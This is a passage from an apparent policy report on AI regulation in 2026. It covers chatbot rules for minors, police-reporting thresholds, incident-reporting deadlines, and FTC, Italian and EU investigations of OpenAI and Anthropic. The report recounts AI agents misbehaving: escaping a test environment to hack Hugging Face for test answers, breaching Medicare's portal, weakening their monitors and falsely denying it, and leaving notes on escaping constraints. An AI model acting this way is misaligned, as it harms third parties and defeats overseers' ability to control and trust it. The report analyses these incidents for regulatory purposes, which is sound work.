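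The choice partly protects children, some of whom are in distress because of their parents. The company does not have to notify a parent if doing so could put the child at risk of serious harm, and it must tell the child that it is contacting the parent. But its staff must judge from a chat log whether the child's home is safe.

The fines could be much larger than those under SB 53 because they are multiplied by the number of children affected. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million, 50 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. Audits are less open, since the company must post only a high-level summary. It must send a fuller summary to the attorney general, who can demand the complete report only for cause and must then keep it confidential. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue do not need audits until 2032, although some apps marketed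 as companions come from small companies.

The timetable also leaves a six-month gap. SB 243's rules for minors end on 1 January 2027, when Adam's Law takes effect, but most of their replacements do not apply until 1 July. Until then, the state will have no specific rule requiring chatbots to avoid sexual images with minors or remind them to take breaks. The practical effect may be small, because the suicide protocol for all users continues and a company that dropped its other protections would risk lawsuits.

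### OpenAI's support and the objections

OpenAI backed the bill. In a letter to Newsom on 28 August, OpenAI (2026) said SB 1119 built on safety measures it already supported. In January 2026 it had joined Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group, in supporting a ballot measure with similar aims. The Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill by 39 votes to none, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). An analysis for the California Legislature lists the California Chamber of Commerce among the opponents.

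Just before the final vote, lawmakers limited families to suing over actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. The general rules in SB 243 still allow $1,000 per violation. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that Altman had tried to reach Newsom around the time of the change. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly that week, and it is unclear whether Altman influenced the change.

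The duty to determine every user's age is the part of Adam's Law that affects adults most. On phones, companies will mostly use an age signal from the operating system, which a separate California law requires. In a web browser, they will have to meet a standard that the attorney general is still writing. Eichen and Leong report that the draft allows facial analysis, identity documents and cryptographic methods that confirm an age without revealing anything else. It does not accept a user's own statement of age. It is less certain that companies could predict age from someone's chat habits, as OpenAI's system does. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law also requires age estimation, and Eichen and Leong think largely the same methods will satisfy both states.

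Cryptographic checks would address much of the privacy objection, if companies use them. The law also bans the sale of personal information that a chatbot has gathered from a child. That protection would have mattered at Character.AI. Brinsa reports that a bidder in bankruptcy proceedings offered $10 million for a package that included the app and its users' chat histories.

Free speech is a harder problem. The US Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic websites in June 2025, but most of what ChatGPT produces is lawful for minors to read. In 2011 the same court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children. A daily limit on conversations with a chatbot is milder than a ban, and parents can lift it, but it still restricts a teenager who wants to ask about history or abuse at home. Lecher reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights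 group, made a similar objection to the social media law Newsom signed on the same day, saying it would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". Adam's Law does allow chatbots to give children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

### Tumbler Ridge and reports to the police

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems detected conversations about gun violence. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that about a dozen employees knew of the case and that some wanted to tell the police. OpenAI decided not to because it saw no credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone. It contacted the police after the shooting.

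OpenAI had said in August 2025 that human reviewers looked at conversations in which a user seemed to be planning to harm others, and could refer a case to the police if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. To respect users' privacy, it did not refer people who were a danger only to themselves. The standard resembles the duty of therapists in California, where the state Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. But OpenAI's reviewers have less information than a therapist who knows the patient, because they see only text, which may be fiction.

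Canada had no law that required OpenAI to report the account. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the company's representatives to Ottawa on 24 February and said afterwards that he was disappointed they had brought no substantial new safety measures. He kept open the possibility of legislation. Two days later OpenAI wrote to him with several changes:

- It would refer cases more readily, even if the user had not named a target, a method and a time.
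- Experts in mental health and behaviour would help it assess difficult cases.
- It would set up a direct contact with Canadian police.
- It would look harder for banned users who return, since the shooter had opened a second account that OpenAI found only after the attack.

OpenAI said it would have told the police about the account under the new rules. Altman apologised to the town in April. A minister had obtained the change within days, with no statute to enforce. In December, US attorneys general had asked only that companies publish rules on when they would contact the police, the fifteenth of their measures.

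A report to police in June 2025 might not have prevented the shooting. Officers had already visited the shooter's home over mental-health concerns, and had once removed guns and later returned them. Descriptions of gun violence from the shooter's ChatGPT conversations could have changed how officers saw those visits, or only added to a file they were already unable to act on.

The looser standard will also send police to more people who planned nothing. Would-be killers are much rarer than people with suicidal thoughts, so the share of false alarms is likely to be higher than in the suicide example unless reviewers are very good at telling threats from fiction. People who fear being reported may also stop confiding in a chatbot and could then miss its advice to get help. This is the strongest privacy argument for a high reporting threshold, and it applies equally to the people most likely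 to be dangerous.

The public needs data to judge where the threshold should be, and California's laws will provide only some of it. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report how often they referred users to crisis services, but not how often they told the police about users or how many of those users turned out to be harmless.

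## Reporting incidents

Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report some failures of their models. New York will do the same from January 2027, and companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have promised to report serious incidents to the AI Office. These reports are separate from the ones OpenAI makes to the police about dangerous users.

### What counts as an incident

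California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents". The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, which in effect means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.
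- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

The first three kinds require someone to have suffered harm already. Only the fourth can work as an early warning.

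The list in New York's amended RAISE Act is almost identical, according to the New York State Senate's bill text. The definition that the legislature passed in 2025 was much broader. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that it covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting without a user's request. Lawmakers replaced that definition before it took effect.

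The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers much smaller events (GPAI means general-purpose AI). These include a single death or serious harm to one person's mental health, even if the model contributed only indirectly. A suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT could therefore be reportable in Europe if OpenAI thought the chatbot was reasonably likely to have contributed.

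The Code does not explain how bad a cyber breach must be to count as "serious". Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the reporting criteria among the questions the Code leaves open, which gives companies some leeway.

### The deadlines

| Rule | Event | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | The developer discovers it | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
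| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the risk | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | The developer determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
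| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the risk | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
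| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | Same | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code | A person's death | Same | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Same | 15 days | Same |
| EU Code | Any of the four EU events, while unresolved | The company files its first report | An update at least every 4 weeks | Same |
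| EU Code | Any of the four EU events, once resolved | The company has taken corrective measures | A final report within 60 days | Same |

The California Assembly described the 15 days as running from the incident, but the enacted law counts them from its discovery. A developer that takes three months to notice an incident therefore still has 15 days to report it. New York's law has the same weakness, though its second trigger stops a company from gaining time by delaying a formal conclusion. In the EU, a company that is unaware its own model was responsible for a hack can know about the hack for weeks before the reporting period begins.

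A report to California need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of a model. A first report under the EU Code must also identify the victims and describe the chain of events and the company's response. Later reports add an analysis of the cause, including any safeguards that failed.

### What stays confidential

The public cannot get incident reports from California or New York through a records request. According to the text reproduced by CounselStack, California's emergency office and attorney general may share them with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. In New York, the new office must consider sending them to the state's attorney general (New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026)).

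Both states will publish anonymised totals once a year. California's first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first report is due a year later. The EU Code doesn't require anyone to publish the reports.

This makes it almost impossible for outsiders to check whether a company reported a particular incident. In California, members of the public can file their own reports, so an organisation that a model has hacked could tell the state itself. The office must review reports from developers, but it doesn't have to review those from the public.

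If a developer's model harms an organisation, none of the three sets of rules requires the developer to tell that organisation. Ordinary data-breach laws mostly require the organisation that held the data to notify people, which it can't do until it knows about the breach.

The developer is also the first to decide whether an event qualifies as a reportable incident. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes an internal response plan that covers more than the law requires. Reports of potential incidents can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff assess the severity of each incident, investigate it and then analyse whether any law requires a report. OpenAI promises to meet the legal deadlines, but it does not publish the criteria it uses to rate severity.

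### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test environment had no direct internet access, but agents running the models got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July. The agents mostly used another model, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

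- **27 June:** A security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents inside its own network. Staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the test (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)).
- **9 to 13 July:** The agents attacked Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the breach, which it had detected earlier that week, according to OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It did not know whose model was behind it. It had reported the attack to law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens (Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026)).
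- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own test.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found evidence that its agents might be responsible and contacted Hugging Face again.
- **21 July:** OpenAI published its first account.
- **28 July:** OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and said it would continue to notify the owners of the services.
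- **26 August:** OpenAI published a full technical report.

OpenAI and the attorneys general describe the discovery differently. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had found the activity internally. In a letter of 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues argued that OpenAI worked out its role only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. OpenAI's technical report mostly supports the attorneys general on the order of events. Hugging Face found the attack first, and OpenAI's alert of 19 July concerned activity in OpenAI's own systems, which staff did not yet connect with Hugging Face. But OpenAI made the connection itself within about a day of that alert.

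### Which deadlines applied?

If the clock started on 20 July, the deadlines would have been as follows.

| Rule | Report due | Did the duty apply? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 15 days | 4 August | Probably not |
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | 23 July | No; the act was not yet in force |
| EU Code, 5 days | 25 July | Probably, unless the exemption for research covers the test |

OpenAI told the public before any of these dates. It has not said whether it also filed a report with California or the AI Office.

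SB 53's reporting duty covers any frontier model, released or not, so it can apply even though one model was unreleased and the other was under test. California's reporting form includes a specific question about internal use. OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it probably used enough computing power to count as a frontier model.

The main obstacle is the definition of an incident. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and there is no sign that the damage came close to $1 billion, even counting intangible property, as the law does. The 24-hour rule did not apply either, because nobody's life appeared to be in danger.

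In the fourth kind of incident, a model deceives its developer. The agents gained control of parts of OpenAI's research systems without permission. OpenAI could reply that it designed the test to make models hack, so any such behaviour falls under the exception for tests. The state could answer that OpenAI meant the models to attack only the test's targets, not OpenAI or Hugging Face. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception and that their conduct demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Constantin's view that the attack fell outside SB 53 is probably right, but it is less certain for this duty than for the rest of the law.

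In the EU, the Code's reporting duty covers a model's entire life cycle, and its definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards. OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that the version of Sol in the test was a different model from the one on the market. A cyberattack on another company's production systems also fits the Code's five-day category much better than it fits anything in SB 53. However, the Commission could not fine companies for breaking these duties until 2 August, and European officials are still examining whether the AI Act's research exemption applies.

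A 15-day deadline counted from the alert of 27 June would have fallen on 12 July, while the attack was still going on. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, more than a week before the attack began. But on 27 June there was no known victim, and OpenAI's staff did not think they had found anything serious enough to stop the test. The Code's term for an event that could have become a serious incident but did not is a "near miss". Companies have to report patterns of near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident that did happen.

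### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's three breaches

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, as Information Age reported in November in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

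OpenAI therefore told the Australian government at least two months after the breach, but told Hugging Face the day after the alert that started OpenAI's investigation. Part of the Australian delay may have come from slow detection, which breaks no deadline. How long OpenAI knew before telling the government depends on when it discovered the breach.

SB 53 would not have helped Australia much. A breach with minor effects falls far below the law's thresholds for harm, and a report would have gone to an office in California that had no duty to forward it. The EU Code might have led to an earlier report, since it covers serious cyberattacks and doesn't explicitly require the victims to be European. But a breach with minor direct effects may not be serious enough to require a report, and any report would have gone to Brussels.

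Anthropic disclosed similar failures. During tests in the summer, its Claude model reached the internet and attacked three organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic has also signed the Code, so the five days would have started once it knew that Claude was involved. If it discovered the three attacks close together, it could have covered them in one report under the Code, as long as it met the deadline for the first.

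Two companies had the same kind of accident within a few months, which suggests that the problem goes beyond one badly built test at OpenAI. Other developers would have struggled to learn this from California's confidential system. Even if both companies had filed reports, the state's first public summary would not have been due until January 2027, and it would not have named them.

### OpenAI's published cases

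OpenAI has also published cases in which its agents misbehaved. By 16 October 2026 it had published 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. On 20 October it described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. ABC News reported that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

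The case of the false denial comes closer than the Hugging Face attack to the fourth kind of incident in SB 53, because the agent weakened its developer's monitoring and gave a false account of doing so. Whether OpenAI had to report it depends on whether the denial was part of how the agent got round the monitoring or came only afterwards, and on whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's word "benign" suggests that it might see no such increase in risk, but a regulator might reasonably disagree.

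The series gives the public much more than the law does. Readers can compare cases and see that agents keep making the same kinds of mistake, such as reading too much into an instruction. Other companies can check whether their own agents do the same. Many cases would probably never have reached a regulator, because nobody was hurt.

But OpenAI decides which cases to publish, when, and in how much detail. It published cases from May and June in the autumn, too late to help anyone contain the damage. No rule requires OpenAI to continue the series, and readers can't tell what share of all such cases the 19 published ones represent. A competitor that publishes nothing may look safer because nobody knows about its failures. This is an argument for requiring every large developer to publish at least part of such a series.

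### Would wider duties produce better reports?

OpenAI's series suggests that regulators could manage the number of reports under a wider duty, despite the objection that minor reports would overwhelm them. If ten developers each reported 19 cases over a similar period, an office would receive 190 reports, which a small staff could read.

Companies would have to report far more incidents if the duty covered everything an agent did without permission. Astra attacked forbidden targets dozens of times in UK AISI's tests alone. Companies run far more agents every day than UK AISI tested, and many of the agents' errors are ordinary, such as deleting the wrong virtual machine. New York's original definition could have led to this many reports if companies had read it broadly. A duty limited to cases where a model enters another organisation's systems would exclude most of these errors but still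 cover the incidents involving Hugging Face, Medicare and Anthropic's three victims.

Another objection is that companies will be less candid if officials can use their reports against them. There is some evidence for this. In their August 2026 letter, the 15 attorneys general quoted OpenAI's own disclosure when they listed the documents they wanted it to keep. A cautious lawyer might conclude that OpenAI should have written less. OpenAI still published its technical report three weeks later and continued its series of cases into October. But OpenAI is under intense public scrutiny, and a less well-known developer might stay silent.

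Aviation has a partial solution. Pilots in the United States can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise them for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. The programme excludes accidents and crimes. SB 53 keeps reports from the public but does not similarly protect developers from penalties sought by the attorney general. Such protection would be harder to justify for a company that had ignored a clear warning.

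The 2026 cases also show that a shorter deadline would solve only part of the problem. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing but told the victim quickly once it knew. A better response to the June alert might have prevented the attack. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that early signs of an incident are often scattered and easily lost, which is why the European Commission wants companies to record them continuously. A company could keep these records for an investigator without sending each one to a regulator.

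New York may be able to require more without a new statute, because its office can consider additional reporting requirements, including information about what happens after an incident (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026)). OpenAI's August proposal to California would make developers monitor models before release, which would address the failure at Hugging Face more directly than a deadline would.

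The Australian case calls for a different remedy, a duty to warn victims directly, because the people responsible for the portal needed to know. This would not burden a regulator, since most notices would go elsewhere. Developers might send some false alarms when they were unsure what their agents had done, but replacing a password unnecessarily is a minor inconvenience compared with leaving a stolen one in use for two months.

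## Answering an investigation

In an investigation, officials choose the questions instead of relying on a company's own description of an incident. They can ask for test results, emails and complaints that were not written for outsiders. OpenAI has faced such questions since 2023, first about privacy and honest advertising, and more recently about agents that broke into other organisations' computers.

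### The FTC's 49 questions

In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena it uses to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. If a company refuses to answer, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The agency normally keeps these investigations secret, but *The Washington Post* published a partly redacted copy of the demand on 13 July.

The FTC asked 49 questions and requested 17 categories of documents, according to the law firm Mintz (2023). It wanted to know whether OpenAI had acted unfairly or deceptively in its handling of personal data, or in exposing consumers to harm, including damage to their reputations. ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* describes the main topics:

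- **Advertising:** copies of OpenAI's advertisements, and how it described the accuracy and reliability of its models
- **Training data:** where the data came from, whether OpenAI had scraped or bought it, and how it removed personal information
- **Users' data:** what OpenAI kept, for how long, and when it refused requests to delete it
- **False statements about people:** complaints OpenAI had received, and what it did to prevent such statements
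- **Security:** a bug in March 2023 that showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and any attacks that used hidden instructions to manipulate a model
- **Outside software:** how OpenAI checked the companies that connected their products to its models

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI facing FTC investigation over potentially deceptive business practices* (2023) reported that the FTC also told OpenAI to describe in detail how it assessed risk and safety before releasing a new language model. To learn about problems after release, the FTC asked for complaints about each of the "safety challenges" OpenAI had listed in its own GPT-4 system card, which included false answers, disinformation, weapons and hacking.

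If OpenAI told the public that it tested its models thoroughly but its documents showed otherwise, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive.

### Senator Cruz's objection

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, on 11 September 2023, arguing that Congress had never authorised the agency to police AI (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023). He said the FTC had traditionally acted on the harm a product caused when people used it, and that examining a model's design was like regulating the design of mobile phones to stop unwanted sales calls.

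Cruz also thought that questions about bias and disinformation would lead the FTC to regulate speech. He objected that the agency wanted OpenAI to "snitch on" users who had written prompts to get around ChatGPT's filters. He asked how the demand had leaked and whether the FTC already had evidence that OpenAI had broken the law.

The FTC did not need that evidence, because the law lets it send a demand when it has reason to believe someone may hold material relevant to a possible violation. Questions about a data leak and advertising are also ordinary work for a consumer-protection agency. Cruz had a stronger point about disinformation, because a false political claim from a chatbot may be harmful without breaking any law the FTC enforces.

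### No public result, and a second demand

The FTC does not appear to have announced a lawsuit, a settlement or a decision to close the 2023 inquiry. That does not prove the agency found nothing. Many FTC investigations end without action, and the agency only sometimes publishes a letter saying so. Its priorities also changed. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC investigations begun under President Biden, to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation.

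A settlement could have changed how OpenAI worked. The Regulatory Review's *OpenAI Investigation Puts AI Companies on Notice* gives two earlier examples. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion and accepted new privacy requirements, including closer supervision of outside apps. Flo Health, which makes a period-tracking app, had to tell users that it had disclosed their health information and instruct the companies that received the information to destroy it. Flo Health is the better guide to what OpenAI might have faced, because Facebook was penalized for breaking an earlier FTC order and OpenAI was under no such order.

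The FTC sent new demands on 14 October 2026, this time to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each was more than 50 pages long, compared with 20 in 2023. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It also plans to make senior executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

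Republicans now lead the FTC, but Cruz's question about its authority remains. The direct victim of the attack by OpenAI's agents was another company, Hugging Face. To bring a consumer case, the FTC would have to show that the attack injured consumers or that OpenAI had misled its customers about safety, which may be why the agency wants the marketing materials.

### How Italy got ChatGPT changed in four weeks

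Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, acted sooner than the FTC and had more effect. It opened its case on 30 March 2023, ten days after the bug that exposed users' conversation titles, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*. The Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there the next day.

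In April the Garante told OpenAI what it had to do before the service could return, and gave it later deadlines for some of the work:

1. Publish a clear notice on how it used personal data, including for training.
2. Justify training under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by users' consent or by OpenAI's legitimate interests. It could no longer rely on its contract with users.
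3. Let people object to the use of their data and have false information about them corrected or deleted, even if they had never used ChatGPT.
4. Ask users their age immediately, and introduce a proper age check by the end of September.
5. Pay for an information campaign in the Italian media by mid-May.

OpenAI restored access on 28 April. By then it had published more information about training, added a form for objections and begun asking Italian users to confirm their age. It had not yet built a way to verify their answers, so the Garante allowed ChatGPT back based partly on what OpenAI had promised to do.

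### The fine and the court ruling

The Garante continued investigating and fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024, which it announced on 20 December. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described it as the first fine on a generative AI service under the GDPR. The Garante alleged five violations, which ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* lists. OpenAI had:

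- failed to report the March 2023 data breach to the authority
- trained its models without a legal basis
- given people inadequate information in its privacy policy
- failed to verify users' ages
- never run the information campaign

The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. OpenAI called the decision disproportionate and said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period concerned.

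OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. The Court of Rome suspended the decision on 21 March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court considered only the first ground, which concerned the Garante's power to decide the case.

Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in the EU deals mostly with that country's privacy authority. OpenAI had no European office when the data breach happened, so any national authority could act. In February 2024, during the Italian investigation, OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for its European users. The Garante passed any continuing violations to the Irish authority but kept the older ones. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the court ruled that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI at all.

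The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully. PPC Land sees the case as evidence of a structural weakness in European privacy enforcement. A company that can change regulators late in an investigation may escape a decision that took one regulator 19 months to reach. OpenAI also had an ordinary reason to choose Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, but whatever its motive, the incentive to change regulators exists.

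The EU's AI Act avoids this problem for the models themselves, because the European Commission supervises them directly. A developer cannot get a different regulator by opening an office in another country.

### What the Commission can demand since August

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models.

| Power | What the Commission can do |
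|---|---|
| Information requests | Demand documents and answers from a provider |
| Evaluations | Test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so |
| Corrective measures | Require a provider to comply or reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Fines | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The percentage exceeds the fixed sum for any company with turnover above €500 million. A company that has broken no safety rule can still be fined for obstruction. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation.

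The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the detailed procedure. To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand its source code and weights, access to the computers that run it, and at least as much access as the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging so the company cannot watch what the evaluators do.

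This is much more than most outside testers get when they evaluate a model under an agreement with its developer. When the Commission chooses outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with the provider or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months. That could make it harder to appoint some of the organisations that know these models best.

The Commission can ask questions and test a model before it opens formal proceedings. If it then intends to fine the company, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can see the evidence, though only its outside lawyers and experts can see most of the confidential parts. The Commission has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine. It can reopen a closed case if the company's answers prove incomplete or misleading.

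The Commission can keep a model off the market before proceedings begin if it has initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex (2026) in September that the AI Office could not restrict models from the European market. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's power. He also argued that a restriction might achieve little if people could still reach the model online. This is a serious problem for models anyone can download, but OpenAI showed in Italy that it could block ChatGPT in a single country.

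The Commission may be limited more by staffing than by its legal powers. The unit responsible for enforcement had 36 people when it took on these powers, The Next Web reported. It can call on a panel of 60 independent experts, and the public can send it complaints through an online tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The EU spent months asking Anthropic for access to Mythos before the company agreed in June. Since August, it has been able to set a deadline for such requests.

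### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission began with broad information requests, which it had sent to more than 30 AI companies around the world by early September, according to MLex. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some.

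The next requests concerned the summer's breaches. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office some documents, but that the office judged them insufficient and demanded more. The Commission asked for more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Virkkunen said it was also asking companies more generally about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The security questions covered whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

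On 9 October the European Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on models that had escaped human control, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The experts thought many such incidents might go unreported. They also warned that leading developers were investing in more powerful models while their security remained inadequate.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. According to Stanciuc, it could open them in December or wait until January. A Commission spokesperson was more cautious in public, saying it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law, and the Commission could still close the proceedings without a fine.

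### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except for testing "in real world conditions". Whether this exemption protects OpenAI and Anthropic has become the main legal dispute in the inquiry. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the dispute as a question about the Act's scope.

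Scannell told Euronews that the Act does not apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping during a test. He said it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service. The Act's wording partly supports him. It defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. That definition fits a planned trial much better than an accidental escape.

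An anonymous Commission official took the opposite view, according to a Euronews report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The official said the Commission would not police the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The attack affected some of Hugging Face's customers in the EU.

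The comparison explains why the Commission wants to act, but it would make a poor legal rule. Two companies could run equally careless tests, and only the one whose agent happened to reach a European company would have broken the law. The Commission has told MLex that internal use of a model, including tests like these, might count as placing it on the market. If so, the exemption would cover very little testing, since almost all of it is internal.

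Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the exemption should not create a "regulatory black hole" when an agent leaves a controlled environment and operates in the real world. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) shows that researchers can already lose this protection by publishing their models on platforms such as GitHub, and may then have to meet the same duties as companies. OpenAI's case differs because it did not choose to let its agents out.

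The Commission has a better argument, which applies wherever the agents went. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that may come from developing the models, as well as from selling them. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On this view, the attack is evidence that OpenAI had not met this requirement.

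This argument is strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released that model on the day the attack on Hugging Face began, so it would struggle to rely on an exemption for work done before a model reaches the market. The argument is weaker for the unreleased research prototype that did most of the hacking. The Commission would also have to show either that its new powers to impose fines cover conduct from July, or that the failures continued after 2 August.

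Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to settle the question now. He told MLex that the Commission's plan to judge each incident separately "is not enough for legal certainty", and that the Act would need updating if the exemption covered agents that enter the market on their own. A clear rule would also help developers, who need to know before a test which safeguards the law requires.

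### The letter from 15 attorneys general

In the United States, the states acted before the Commission did. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General and 14 fellow Republicans wrote to Altman about the attack on Hugging Face and made three demands.

They wanted OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including everything about the attack and how OpenAI discovered it, the prototype, earlier intrusions, and the safety rules for its tests. They also wanted any complaints or recommendations about adding safeguards, which could show whether employees had warned the company. Another category was notes that an agent had reportedly left for future versions of itself, explaining how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. If OpenAI destroyed such material and a lawsuit followed, a court could punish it.

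The attorneys general also told OpenAI not to punish employees who reported unlawful or harmful activities. They asked it to stop all internal tests that push models towards advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them in a controlled and responsible way.

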